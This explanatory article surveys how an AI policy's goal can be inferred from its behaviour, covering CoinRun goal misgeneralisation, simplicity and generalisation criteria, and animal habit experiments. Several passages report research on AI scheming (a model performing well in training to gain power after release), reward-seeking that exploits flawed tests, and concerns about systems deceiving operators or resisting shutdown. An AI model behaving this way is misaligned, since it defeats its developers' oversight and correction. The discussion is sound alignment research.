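# Inferring which goal an AI policy pursues from its behaviour: simplicity, generalisation and efficiency criteria

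## What it means to read a goal off a policy's behaviour

Inferring a goal from behaviour means working out what a system is trying to bring about by looking at what it does. This was rarely necessary with older computer programs, because a programmer had written the objective into the code. Machine learning instead produces a policy, a rule that turns a system's observations into actions, by adjusting many numbers until the rule scores well on some measure. Nobody writes a goal into those numbers, so an observer has to find out afterwards whether the policy pursues a goal, and which one. Behaviour is the most accessible evidence. AI researchers and philosophers have proposed several criteria for identifying a policy's goal: how short the goal's description is, whether the policy still reaches the goal when its surroundings change, how directly it gets there, and how well the goal predicts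 its actions.

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level, gets past enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. Suppose that the coin is always at the far right, next to a wall, and that touching the coin ends the level. A policy runs right, jumps over whatever is in the way and picks up the coin. Its goal might be the coin, but it might equally be the right-hand end of the level, or even the wall. Langosco, Koch and colleagues, who trained policies on levels of this kind, raised the wall as a candidate in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). All three goals predict the same behaviour on these levels, so watching more of them would not show which goal the policy has. The designers rewarded only the coin, but that does not settle the question either, because training selects policies by their score, and a policy that seeks the coin scores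 the same on these levels as one that seeks the right-hand end.

The answer matters for AI safety because a system can keep its skills in a new setting while pursuing something its designers never intended. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. They argue that it may be more dangerous than plain failure because a competent system with the wrong goal can reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incompetent one causes accidents. They also worry that highly advanced systems could deceive their operators and resist shutdown. Developers could catch a wrong goal before release if behaviour in testing revealed which goal a policy had acquired. But when that behaviour is consistent with several goals, good test results are much weaker evidence about what the system will do elsewhere.

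### Terms

The formal work takes its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a score. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gives the standard picture, in which a system interacts with an environment over a series of time steps. The environment is always in some state, such as the full layout of a CoinRun level with the position of every enemy. At each step the system takes an action (jump) and receives an observation (the picture on the screen), which may show only part of the state. A policy, written π, gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, for each history of actions and observations so far. "Always press right" is a policy, and so is a large neural network that takes the screen image as input and chooses which button to press.

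A reward function assigns a number to each step. In CoinRun, the reward is 10 for touching the coin and 0 for everything else. A utility function assigns a number to an outcome or a whole history, with higher numbers for more preferred ones. A traveller's utility function might assign 1 to every history that ends at home before midnight and 0 to the rest. The word "goal" can also mean, in a narrower formal sense, a function that picks out target states in each environment, such as those in which the character is touching the coin. A policy is optimal for a reward or utility function if no other policy has a higher expected total reward or expected utility. For example, a noughts-and-crosses program that never loses is optimal for the goal of not losing.

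Reinforcement learning derives a policy from a reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour, given assumptions about how the actor chooses. Similarly, a passenger who sees the driver brake at every amber light infers that the driver puts safety above speed. The description complexity, or Kolmogorov complexity, of an object is written K and is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. A string of a million zeros has a very low K, while the record of a million coin tosses almost always has a K close to a million.

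### Dennett's three stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *True Believers* (1981), treated ascribing beliefs and desires as a matter of prediction, and compared three ways of predicting what a thing will do. Someone taking the physical stance works out what the thing is made of and applies the laws of physics, roughly as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. Someone taking the design stance ignores the material and assumes that the thing will do what it is designed to do. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. That prediction fails if someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, and predicting what the clock will do then requires the physical stance.

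Dennett calls the third the intentional stance. The predictor treats the thing as a rational agent and works out what it ought to believe and desire, given its place in the world and its purpose. The predictor then expects it to act to further those desires in light of those beliefs. For example, a chess player takes this stance when expecting a computer to leave a knight alone because capturing it would mean losing a rook.

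On Dennett's view, a system needs nothing more to have beliefs and desires than to be predictable, reliably and in volume, by the intentional strategy. Any such system is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". Whether the strategy succeeds is an objective fact, but only someone who adopts it can see the pattern it picks out. So ascribing a goal is justified when it predicts behaviour more accurately than describing the mechanism does, or about as accurately with far less work.

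Dennett applies the intentional strategy to thermostats, clams and apple trees, and he quotes an electrician for whom lightning "always wants to find the best way to ground". Most readers will want to stop before lightning. The natural place to stop is where ascribing wants no longer makes prediction more accurate or easier. For a thermostat, a one-line description of the switch predicts just as well. But Dennett's standard is informal, and it doesn't set how much accuracy to trade for less effort or how many errors make the ascription fail.

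It also gives little help with the CoinRun policy. An observer who asks what the policy ought to desire, given its purpose, will answer "the coin" and predict every run correctly, but one who answers "the right-hand end" will predict them equally well.

### Every policy maximises some utility function

Every policy maximises some utility function. So if we made the intentional stance exact by replacing desires with a utility function, and said that a policy has a goal whenever it maximises one, every policy would count as having a goal.

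Any policy π that picks a single action after each history is optimal for some utility function U. Let U be 1 on complete histories in which every action is the one π picks at that point, and 0 on all others. Whatever the environment does, following π produces a history with utility 1, the maximum, so no policy can do better.

Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), gives a step-by-step version and notes that others had used it before. The utility U(h, a) is 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. Over T steps the policy collects a total of T, and any policy that takes a different action at even one of those steps collects at most T − 1.

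The result also holds without preferences over entire histories. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves it for any policy π that chooses actions, possibly at random, based only on the current state. The reward is 0 for any action that π sometimes takes in that state and −1 for any other action. No policy can total more than 0, and π totals exactly 0, so π is optimal. If π is deterministic, it is the only optimal policy. But if π takes every action with nonzero probability in every state, the reward is 0 everywhere and all policies are optimal.

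Leike and colleagues use the same kind of construction for a different purpose, to show that some reward function would produce acceptable behaviour. They collect all the acceptable histories into a set and reward the system if and only if its history belongs to the set. They call the example trivial and move on to the practical question of whether anyone could represent or learn such a function.

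Saying that a policy maximises some utility function therefore rules out no behaviour. Katja Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) gives the example of a creature that twitches on the ground, which maximises the function that returns 1 for whatever twitch it makes in each situation. More observation doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the policy would do after every possible history. The function is also useless by Dennett's standard, because one must already know what the policy will do next to work out which action the function favours.

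Shah disputes an argument that advanced AI would be dangerous, which rests on coherence arguments. These generalise from cases like the following: someone who would pay a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a cherry, and a third to swap the cherry for an apple ends up with the original apple and three pennies fewer. The best known result of this kind, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, shows that if choices between gambles satisfy a few axioms, they maximise the expected value of some utility function. According to the argument Shah disputes, a highly capable system should have no such losses that people could notice, so people should model it as a maximiser of expected utility, and such maximisers are dangerous. Shah grants that one can model the system this way but denies that anything about danger follows, because one can model every system this way.

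That might make the theorem seem empty. Shah explains that most of its axioms concern gambles, and an observer who only sees a policy produce one history in a world without chance never sees it choose between gambles. The remaining axioms only require preferences to be transitive, and the observer can satisfy this by ranking the actual history above the others. *Revealed Rationality* (2026), a working paper that applies theorems of this family to AI models, uses the result that if a model's behaviour satisfies the axioms, a well-defined objective rationalises it. An earlier version of *Revealed Rationality* cautions that the objective may still be misaligned.

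How much the triviality result proves depends on what the utility function can assign value to. The forum post *A simple toy coherence theorem* allows value only on the final state, and under that restriction a policy can fail to be coherent. Suppose that on its last move a policy enters room X from a place where room Y was also open, but enters Y from another place where X was also open. Both moves can be best only if the two rooms have equal value. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Richard Ngo broadly agrees with Shah but finds the issue more complex. He argues that coherence has real content only after someone has narrowed the preferences to those that humans consider relevant. That seems right, but it leaves the problem of deciding which preferences are relevant.

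Grace accepts the construction but disputes what people conclude from it. She argues that even if every behaviour is consistent with maximising utility, pressure towards coherence can still make some behaviours more likely than others. She also argues that coherence is a relation between behaviour and the preferences inside the system. She imagines two couples in parked cars. One couple is enjoying a rest, while the other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The two cars look the same from outside, but the second will probably drive off once the quarrel is over. Similarly, a twitching creature whose actual preferences conflict may reform itself, and Grace guesses that the reformed creature will usually be more goal-directed.

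She does not claim to know how strong this pressure is. Her argument is about which systems are likely to exist. It does not help an observer who sees only the behaviour, because the facts that would rule out the twitch-by-twitch utility function are inside the creature.

### Whether, how strongly, and which

Discussions of goals in AI often conflate three questions: whether a system has a goal at all, how strongly it pursues that goal, and what the goal is.

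*The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, a short essay, is about whether a system has a goal at all. Its robot finds things that appear blue and shoots them with a laser. Observers try to state its goal but have to keep revising the statement, for instance to allow for holograms. The essay argues that the mistake was to call the robot a blue-minimiser, because the robot runs its program and "minimising blue" is a description that observers have overfitted to the results. The CoinRun policy raises a different difficulty. It copes with enemies and obstacles in levels that vary, and few people would deny that its behaviour has a direction, but they cannot tell which goal gives it that direction. A thermostat is the reverse case, since everyone can name the goal it would have, but it is unclear whether it has one.

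Policies can also differ in how strongly they are directed at a goal. Two policies might both head for the coin, one by the shortest safe route and the other with long detours and pauses. We would naturally call the first more strongly directed at the coin, even if the second eventually collects just as many coins.

Langosco and colleagues build part of this separation into their definition of goal misgeneralisation. They ask whether a mixture of goal-pursuing policies explains a run better than a mixture of bare input-output rules does, and they treat the probability of each reward function, given that run, as a separate calculation. Under the utility function from the triviality proof, every policy has the goal of doing what it does and pursues that goal perfectly, so the questions cannot be separated.

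### Five tests for a definition

In 2021 Shimi, Campolo and Collman reviewed what philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers had written about goal-directedness, the degree to which some goal organises a system's behaviour. They drew five tests from this literature for assessing proposed definitions of goal-directedness, not policies. The tests reflect intuitions that recur in the literature, which the reviewers did not necessarily share. A definition that passes all five fits what people tend to mean by the term, but it could still be wrong about what makes a system dangerous.

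The first test restricts the space of goals. Because of the triviality result, a definition can't count every utility function as a goal. It must use a narrower class or something else, such as goals stated in terms of the system's own concepts. The explainability test, which follows Dennett, is that the definition should provide a way to explain systems by their goals. The more goal-directed a system is, the better that explanation should predict its behaviour compared with a purely mechanical one. The generalisation test is that goal-directedness should go with adapting to changes in the environment. Psychologists have long drawn a similar line between goal-directed behaviour and habit, which is quick and takes little effort but is inflexible.

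Far-sightedness is the most specific to one field of the five. It means that the more goal-directed a system is, the further into the future it considers consequences. Nearly all researchers who worry about AI risk include it, because many of the scenarios that concern them involve long-term plans. Dennett and the psychologists give it no special place, and for them a system that looked only one step ahead could still count as goal-directed.

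The test for the link between goal-directedness and competence divides competence into two parts. The first is how fully a system can achieve its goal across many situations. The definition should require only a minimum of this, because a bad chess player wants to win as much as a good one does, though someone who moved almost at random would reveal no goal. The second is efficiency, or how directly the system moves towards its goal, which should increase with goal-directedness.

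The reviewers also applied the tests to the intentional stance. It did well on explainability, which is its purpose, and on generalisation, because Dennett expects a system in close contact with its surroundings to adjust when they change. It did badly on the first test because Dennett relies on the everyday notion of a desire and never says which desires are eligible. His account therefore doesn't formally exclude a desire to make exactly these twitches in exactly this order.

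## Simplicity: preferring goals with short descriptions

The utility function U in the triviality proof is constructed to fit a single policy π, so describing U requires describing π. A short program can recover π from U by trying each available action after a history and outputting the one that scores 1. Another short program can turn π into U. Their description complexities, K(U) and K(π), therefore differ by at most the length of these conversion programs, which stays the same however long the policy is. If a goal must have a clearly shorter description than the policy it explains, U does not qualify.

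Michele Campolo's *Goals and short descriptions* (2020) develops the idea with mazes. A policy for a maze can be written as a lookup table with one move for each square. With four possible moves, each entry takes two bits, so the table takes 200 bits for a 10-by-10 maze and 20,000 bits for a 100-by-100 maze. Campolo compares such tables with a policy that reinforcement learning produces from a reward of 1 at the exit and the same small penalty on every other square. Given a map of the maze, a rule for recognising the exit is enough to specify this reward, and the same rule works for the larger maze. The goal of getting out of mazes is therefore a very short description of what the policy does in all of them. A reward that gave every square its own value, with no pattern, would not provide a similarly short description, because specifying it would take more bits as the maze grew, just as the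 table does.

Adam Shimi, one of the three reviewers behind the five tests, turned the requirement into a rule. Shimi uses "goal" in the narrow sense, as a way of picking out target states, and counts a goal g as a candidate for π only if K(g) < K(π). The rule is meant to exclude a g that just runs π in each environment and names the states where it ends up. Such a program would normally be longer than π, because it would have to contain both π and a simulator. If a program shorter than π can pick out the same states without running π, for instance because they are all exits, then g passes, as it should, because the policy's end points have a pattern.

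Shimi also gives each goal a complexity score, 1 − 1/K(g), so more complicated goals score higher. A goal of 10 bits scores 0.9 and a goal of 100 bits scores 0.99. Among long goals, the score barely changes. Going from 1,000 bits to 1,010 raises it by about 0.00001, whereas the usual way of turning description length into a probability, which halves the weight for each extra bit, would make the longer goal about a thousand times less likely. This doesn't matter when the score only ranks goals that do equally well in other respects, as Shimi uses it, but it would matter if someone averaged the score with others.

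### Hard cases

Shah objected to Campolo that a policy that always takes action A is extremely simple, yet he would not call it goal-directed. Campolo agreed, mainly because the policy does nothing to ensure it can still take action A if something goes wrong. One could call taking action A its goal, but the policy would be bad at pursuing it. So a short description of a policy's behaviour is not enough to show that it has a goal.

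Shimi's rule handles this case better because it compares the goal with the policy, whereas Campolo compares the reward with the size of the environment. Hardly any goal is shorter than "always take A", so that policy has almost no candidate goals. Much the same is true of the thermostat, since "heat when it is below 20 degrees" is about as short as "keep it at 20 degrees". A few degenerate goals, such as "be in any state at all", may still qualify. Excluding them requires a separate correction for goals that are too easy to reach.

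By contrast, most random lookup tables have no description much shorter than themselves, because there are too few short programs to describe them all. Fewer than one table in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the table. The made-to-measure function for a random table is therefore about as long as the table, and the behaviour has no regularity that would allow a shorter one. But Shimi's rule excludes very few goals for such a table. "Reach the exit" is far shorter than a patternless table of 20,000 bits, so it passes, even though a policy following the table would usually go round in circles. Passing the rule only makes a goal eligible, and other criteria must determine whether the policy pursues it.

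The goal "choose actions that begin with the letter A" is short and carries over to any environment where the actions have names. A policy that fits it might advance in one place, ask in another and attack in a third, with no pattern to which of these it picks, so K(π) is large. Few people would say the policy is pursuing this goal. One participant in the discussion of Campolo's post suggested a test of locality for such cases, because a goal that concerns only the policy's own output is very local. Shimi's format has a similar effect. A goal there has to pick out states of the environment, so this one can't be expressed unless the state includes a record of the last action. The goal is also short only because the actions have English names. If someone relabelled them with random codes, the goal's description would have to list the codes.

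### An optimal policy can be hardly longer than its goal

A more ambitious use of description length would be to identify policies that contain much more than a specification of their goals. The rule for recognising checkmate takes a few lines, while good chess seems to take a vast amount of knowledge. If K(π) were far greater than K(g), the difference might show how much intelligence the policy adds.

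It wouldn't, because a program can search for the policy. Take a finite set of environments, each with finitely many states, and a limit on the number of steps. Write a program that contains a description of these environments and of the goal g. The program generates every possible policy, tries each one in every environment, and keeps the one that does best at reaching g. If several tie, it keeps the first in alphabetical order. It then acts as that policy would. This program is a complete description of an optimal policy π, so

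K(π) ≤ K(g) + K(environments) + c,

where c is the length of the search instructions. The search would be hopeless in practice. Even for the maze of 10 by 10 squares there are 4^100 lookup tables, or about 10^60. But K counts only the length of a program and ignores how long it runs.

A commenter on Campolo's post illustrated the difficulty with a chess program like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system. Suppose that the code for recognising checkmate takes 100 bytes, the training code 50,000 bytes and the trained network a billion bytes. Which of these is the complexity of the player? The commenter realised that K can't be much above 50,000 bytes, because a program of about that length could spend a year training the network and then start playing. K therefore leaves out almost everything that seems impressive about the network. One remedy, which Vanessa Kosoy has proposed, is to penalise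 computation as well as length.

The bound also creates a problem for Shimi's rule. If a policy pursues g perfectly and breaks ties in a regular way, K(π) can exceed K(g) by at most the bits needed to describe the environments and the search instructions. If the policy takes thousands of arbitrary detours, K(π) can exceed K(g) by thousands of bits, so a wide gap may reflect only the detours. In very simple environments, K(π) can even be smaller than K(g). If every level of a game is a flat corridor, the best way to reach the right-hand end is to press right all the time, and that policy may well have a shorter description than the goal. The rule would then exclude the goal, although the policy achieves it perfectly.

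The inequality is more useful in the other direction. If π is the only optimal policy for g, then g must contain nearly all the information in π that the environments do not supply. So no short goal singles out a patternless table of actions for a plain 100 by 100 grid. This distinguishes the table from the policy that heads for the exit, even allowing for the objection that a program could search.

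### Which programming language

The value of K depends on the choice of programming language. Switching languages changes K by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one into the other. Campolo acknowledges this dependence and replies that the core of the analysis holds if we imagine all the programs in the same language.

Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, relies on the same constant. Fernandez proposes that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour does so by modelling it as an expected-utility maximiser. A robot that only twitches fails this test, because a program that prints "twitch" over and over predicts its behaviour just as well as one that models the world and works out which twitch the robot's utility function favours, and is shorter. Fernandez argues that people who use different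 languages will disagree about how goal-directed a system is by no more than a constant.

Shah replied that this kind of definition may describe the observer's ignorance more than the system. Many of his relatives have no better model of a laptop than as something pursuing a goal, but that gives them no reason to fear it will take over the world. This is a good objection to Fernandez's looser version of the proposal, in which a system seems goal-directed to you if treating it that way is your best means of predicting it. The objection has less force against the version that uses the shortest program, because the length of that program doesn't depend on what the observer knows.

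The constant is a more serious problem for the shortest program than Fernandez and Campolo suggest. It hardly matters in the mazes, because the difference in length between the table and the rule for recognising exits grows without limit as the mazes grow. But in CoinRun an observer has to choose between "the coin" and "the right-hand end", which are both short. A language with a built-in command for finding coins would shorten the first description, and a language with a command for finding the edge of the level would shorten the second. The constant can easily be larger than either description. Simplicity can therefore rule out goals with absurdly long descriptions, but it may not be able to rank two sensible ones. If the actor may also choose badly, a theorem shows that simplicity cannot determine the actor's preferences even in principle.

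One way to make the choice less arbitrary is to ask what is simple for the network that implements the policy, which is partly an empirical question about training.

### Simplicity as a forecast of what training produces

Researchers also use simplicity before a policy exists, to predict which goal training will produce. If training favours simple goals, an observer whose evidence fits both the coin and the right-hand end has a reason to think the policy is pursuing whichever is simpler for the network. Otherwise, preferring short descriptions is only a convenience and does not help predict what the policy will do on a new level.

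There is good evidence that neural networks favour simple functions. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports experiments in which networks learned simpler mappings faster, and treats this bias as a general property of modern deep learning. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites earlier findings that networks fit simpler functions earlier in training, and that randomly chosen parameters are disproportionately likely to produce a simple function. It suggests that this bias could help correct the mistakes in human feedback. If the feedback is close enough to what people want, the simplest fit to it may be the behaviour they intended, and the network would then ignore the mistakes. But this depends on the mistakes being irregular. If raters consistently prefer answers that merely look good, then "look good to the raters" is also a short description, and it fits the feedback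 better.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to studying goals than work on which functions a network learns early, because its policy has to find something. A mouse moves around an open 11 by 11 grid and receives a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, with more for getting there sooner. In one run, the cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and anywhere on the grid in the rest. The policy first moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. It then headed reliably for the top-left region, passing through the cheese where it could, and went straight to the cheese only in the final stage. Stopping training in the middle would have produced a policy that mostly sought the corner, even though the reward was for cheese throughout.

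The theory behind the experiment describes a trade-off between simplicity and regret, which is how far a policy's expected reward falls short of the best possible. After n episodes, an idealised learner favours policies with a low value of

nG + λ log n,

where G is the regret and λ is a measure of complexity called the local learning coefficient. The coefficient is low when many nearby settings of the network's parameters do almost equally well. Because n grows faster than log n, a simple policy with some regret can win at first but eventually loses to a more complex one with less. Suppose that the simple policy loses 0.01 of reward per episode and that its coefficient is lower by 20. The switch then comes after about 20,000 episodes. If the loss is only 0.001, perhaps because the cheese is seldom away from the corner, the switch comes after about 250,000.

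Elliott and colleagues found, as predicted, that regret fell sharply as complexity rose. But they proved the trade-off only for the idealised learner, and its exact relation to ordinary training remains open. Their measure of complexity also differs from K. During the final stage, the coefficient drifted downwards in every run while the policy barely changed. K depends only on the policy, so it would have stayed almost the same. A forecast that training will favour "simple" goals therefore doesn't automatically support a criterion that uses K.

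Simplicity alone does not determine which goal a policy learns. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares two training objectives in settings where an unintended goal earns almost the same reward as the intended one. The usual objective maximises average reward across the training environments. The alternative minimises regret in the environment where regret is greatest, so a policy can't make up for a rare but serious failure by doing well elsewhere. In theory, the unintended goal can survive approximate training on the first objective but not on the second. In grid-world experiments, regret-based methods were more robust, although they did not always find the policy that the theory describes. Changing the objective altered how heavily the unintended goal was penalised, but not how simple either goal was.

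For large AI systems the argument is more speculative. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) starts from the idea that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever parts of a network led to rewarded actions. It describes three kinds of AI that could each earn the maximum reward. A fitness-seeker wants reward itself, or something closely tied to keeping its influence once developers release it. A schemer wants something in the distant future, such as a world with many paperclips, and performs well in training because release will give it more power to bring that about. A kludge has a bundle of narrower drives, such as passing test cases and getting high scores from the model that grades its answers. Since all three earn the same reward, predicting which one training will produce requires considering what else training favours.

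A single general motivation may take fewer parameters than a bundle of drives, in which case simplicity, one candidate criterion, would favour fitness-seekers and schemers over kludges. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that people who appeal to simplicity here usually mean the simplicity of the goal alone, not of all the weights involved in pursuing it. The difference matters because a goal with a short description may need complex machinery to pursue it.

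Considerations other than simplicity also matter. Speed favours kludges, because narrow drives work faster than reasoning from a distant goal. It also favours fitness-seekers over schemers, because fitness-seekers don't have to work out why being selected would serve some further purpose. Current models also stay fairly close to the behaviour they learned before reinforcement learning, and many never discover tricks that would have earned more reward. A kludge with a separate drive for every context would fit any behaviour, as the made-to-measure function does, but Mallen and Shlegeris expect training to work against very piecemeal bundles, because these do badly in each new training environment while general motivations keep working. If developers use only a handful of reward functions, though, one drive for each may be enough.

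Another reason to expect schemers is that a vast range of long-term goals would lead to the same good performance in training. How far this offsets the simplicity of shorter goals depends on how one counts. Suppose that every extra bit of description halves a goal's weight, and that there are 2^m long-term goals, each m bits longer than "get reward". Their combined weight then equals that of "get reward", so the forecast would be an even chance of some long-term goal, with almost no indication of which one. Simplicity also does little to distinguish between the goals close to reward. *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), a follow-up from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that reward-seeking is a natural hypothesis because reward is a simple goal that needs no unnecessary instrumental reasoning, but that the same is true of other kinds of fitness-seeking.

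All this assumes that the order of events in training matters little, but Mallen and Shlegeris think it may matter a good deal. An AI that is penalised early in training for some trick may never try it again, even if a subtler version would have earned more reward. Their model would then predict poorly. In *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), Mallen adds that the model leaves out reflection, which might be the main influence on what AIs want, and does not adequately cover cultural processes among AIs. Mallen still thinks the model is useful, because motivations that look alike in training can lead to very different behaviour after release. For example, an AI that exploits flawed tests because it wants reward would look for inventive new ways to get it if it became more capable, whereas one that had merely picked up the habit probably would not.

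## Generalisation: reaching the same goal in changed environments

Simplicity cannot settle whether a policy is pursuing the coin or the end of the level, but moving the coin could. If the policy runs past the coin to the end of the level, it was probably not pursuing the coin, however short a description "the coin" has. The test relies on the idea that a system pursuing a goal should still reach it from other starting points and in other surroundings, a criterion much older than machine learning.

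### Plasticity and persistence

In the mid-twentieth century, several philosophers and scientists tried to define purpose by behaviour alone, so that one definition would cover people, salmon and self-steering machines. In 1953, R. B. Braithwaite described the mark of purpose as plasticity, the ability to reach the same end by different routes in different circumstances. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, describes how Ernest Nagel combined plasticity with persistence. A persistent system stays on course despite disturbances because changes inside it compensate for them. Nagel's example was the water content of human blood, which the body keeps at about 90% whether someone has just drunk a litre of water or sweated for an hour.

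A marble in a bowl seems to have both properties. It comes to rest at the bottom wherever someone releases it, and returns there after a nudge. To exclude the marble, Nagel borrowed a further requirement, orthogonality, from the biologist Gerd Sommerhoff. Roughly, the disturbance and the response must be able to vary independently. Kidneys could fail to react to extra water, but the force that pulls a displaced marble back follows from its position in the bowl. Okasha finds this requirement somewhat obscure. He argues that no version of the approach has excluded the marble while also solving the problems of missing goal objects and multiple goals, which the philosopher Israel Scheffler raised in 1959.

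A cat may wait at a mouse hole with no mouse in it, and a salmon may swim towards a home stream that has dried up. Neither can reach its goal from any starting point, so a definition that requires reaching the goal would imply that the animal has none. The definition could be widened to include what would happen in other circumstances, since the cat would catch a mouse if there were one. But it would then also make cream a goal, because the cat would get cream by waiting at the hole if its owner brought some, and this could happen on many different days and in many different ways. Plasticity alone doesn't explain why the mouse is the cat's goal while the cream would be luck.

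Okasha concludes that behaviour leaves the goal heavily underdetermined, and would rather look for an inner representation of it. But an experimenter can still rule out some candidates by separating outcomes that normally occur together. Okasha discusses freshwater plankton that change their depth over the day, an example from the philosopher Larry Wright. Their goal could be to stay at a constant light level or to avoid predators, since the first probably helps with the second. Artificial lights can separate the two. If the plankton follow the lamp even where doing so offers no protection, the light level is the better candidate.

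### Making the outcome worthless

Psychologists who study animal learning instead change how much the animal wants the outcome. Smith and Graybiel (2014), in *Investigating habits*, describe an early experiment by Christopher Adams. Animals learned to press a lever for a reward. Adams then paired the reward with lithium chloride, which made them sick, so they came to dislike the reward. Finally, he gave them the lever again, but pressing it produced nothing, so they couldn't learn during the test that pressing now brought something unpleasant.

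Animals with moderate training pressed the lever less than before, so they must have connected it with that particular reward. Animals that had kept practising long after learning the task continued to press. Psychologists call this a habit, meaning that a cue triggers the action whatever the outcome is now worth.

Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, used a gentler method that also identifies the outcome more precisely. They trained 27 mice to press a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink, giving one group two days on the final training schedule and the other seven. Before each test, a mouse could drink as much as it liked for 45 minutes, either of the flavour it had worked for or of the other one. It then had ten minutes with the lever and no drink. The two-day group pressed much less after filling up on their own flavour than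 after filling up on the other, so fullness alone can't explain the difference. The overtrained seven-day group showed no significant difference.

In a second test, a drink arrived every 20 seconds unless the mouse pressed the lever, which restarted the wait. The overtrained mice pressed more and so got fewer drinks. The two tests match two criteria that Okasha takes from the psychologist Anthony Dickinson. A goal-directed action should depend on whether the animal currently wants the outcome and on whether the action causes it. Okasha considers the causal criterion too strict, because an animal could act on something like beliefs and desires without being able to learn what causes what.

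These experiments count against relying on persistence alone, because an overtrained mouse presses the lever very persistently, but not for the drink. Smith and Graybiel also describe a maze test that closely resembles moving the coin. A rat starts in the south arm of a plus-shaped maze and learns to turn right, into the east arm, for a reward. The experimenter then starts it in the north arm. A rat heading for the place where it was rewarded turns left, into the east arm again, while a rat that has learned a movement turns right, into the west arm. Trained rats often go to the place, whereas overtrained rats may repeat the turn.

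Researchers disagree about how reliably practice turns actions into habits. The review *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* notes many studies in which actions did not become habitual even after extensive training. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, cite five failed attempts to produce habits in healthy people by overtraining. These findings are a problem for theories of how habits form, but not for the test, which only has to detect a habit when there is one.

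Devaluation is harder to apply to an artificial policy. *Predictive representations* (2024) reports that reinforcement learning researchers have modelled goal-directed control as a system that predicts the outcomes of its actions, and habit as one that relies on stored values. The CoinRun policy's only input is the screen, so if its designers set the coin's reward to zero after training, neither its input nor its behaviour would change. The policy would seem purely habitual, even if it tracked the coin perfectly through every new level.

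Schulz and Scheuber propose training an agent built on a language model to earn rewards, then devaluing one of them. They would either set that reward to zero in a separate phase or tell the agent that the reward is now worthless, then test the agent without feedback. They have not run this experiment, and they warn that an agent can solve such simple tasks in many ways, so its behaviour alone would reveal little about how it chooses.

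### Shimi's generalisation factor

Shimi's generalisation factor expresses plasticity as a number between 0 and 1. It assumes that the observer knows the policy's complete behaviour, meaning what it would do in every environment of a chosen finite set. For a goal g and an environment E, take all the starting states from which it is possible to reach a target state. Let share(E) be the fraction of them from which π actually reaches one. Subtracting the goal's triviality, a measure of how easily random actions reach it, gives a score for that environment. The factor is the average score, or 0 if the average is negative:

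gen(g) = max(0, average over E of [share(E) − triviality(E)]).

A goal's triviality is 1/t, where t is the number of steps before a policy that picks actions uniformly at random has more than a chosen probability of being in a target state. Shimi doesn't use the probability that the random policy ever reaches a target state, because in many finite environments it is certain to do so eventually, and almost every goal would then count as trivial.

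For example, a random policy starts at the left end of a corridor of three squares, with the target at the right end. At each step it moves left or right with equal probability, staying where it is if it hits a wall, and the run ends at the target. The probability that it has arrived is 0 after one step, then 0.25, 0.375, 0.5 and 0.59 after the next four. With a threshold of one half, the random policy passes it on the fifth step, so the triviality is 0.2. A policy that reaches the target from every square therefore scores 0.8. The goal "be in any state" scores 0 if steps are counted from 1, because although every policy reaches it from everywhere, the random policy also reaches it immediately, which makes the triviality 1.

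The factor also covers much of what Nagel meant by persistence. Every state counts as a possible starting point, so a gust of wind that blows a character three squares to the left just puts it in a different starting state.

Shimi does not know how to choose or justify the threshold, which is the most important gap in the definition. The definition also doesn't specify where the random policy starts, which matters because the policy may need far fewer steps from the square next to the target than from the other side of a maze. Finally, the share is undefined, as zero divided by zero, in an environment where no state leads to the target, such as one where the salmon's stream has dried up. Leaving such environments out of the average would be a reasonable answer to Scheffler's problem of missing goal objects, because failing to reach a stream that isn't there would then not lower the salmon's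 average.

The triviality correction is also flawed because it depends on how finely movement is divided into steps. If each square of the corridor were split into ten smaller ones, a random walker would need roughly a hundred times as many steps, and the triviality would almost vanish, even though a policy that walks to the end would be doing the same thing as before. The correction works well for goals that are trivial on any scale, but it can't reliably measure how easy other goals are.

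A policy can also get a high factor for many goals at once. A policy that methodically visits every square of a maze reaches the exit from every starting point, but it also reaches every other square, and nearly all of them get a high factor. In CoinRun, a policy that travels from the left end of the level to the right also reaches the middle. The triviality correction removes few of these alternative goals because random actions do not reach them quickly. Ruling them out requires looking at how directly the policy moves towards each goal and whether it carries on after reaching it.

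### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues trained policies on 100,000 CoinRun levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin placed at random. The policies still got past enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Since a policy that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident, they also estimated how often the policies would miss the coin if it were invisible. The policies missed the visible coin somewhat less often than that, so they may have been slightly drawn to it.

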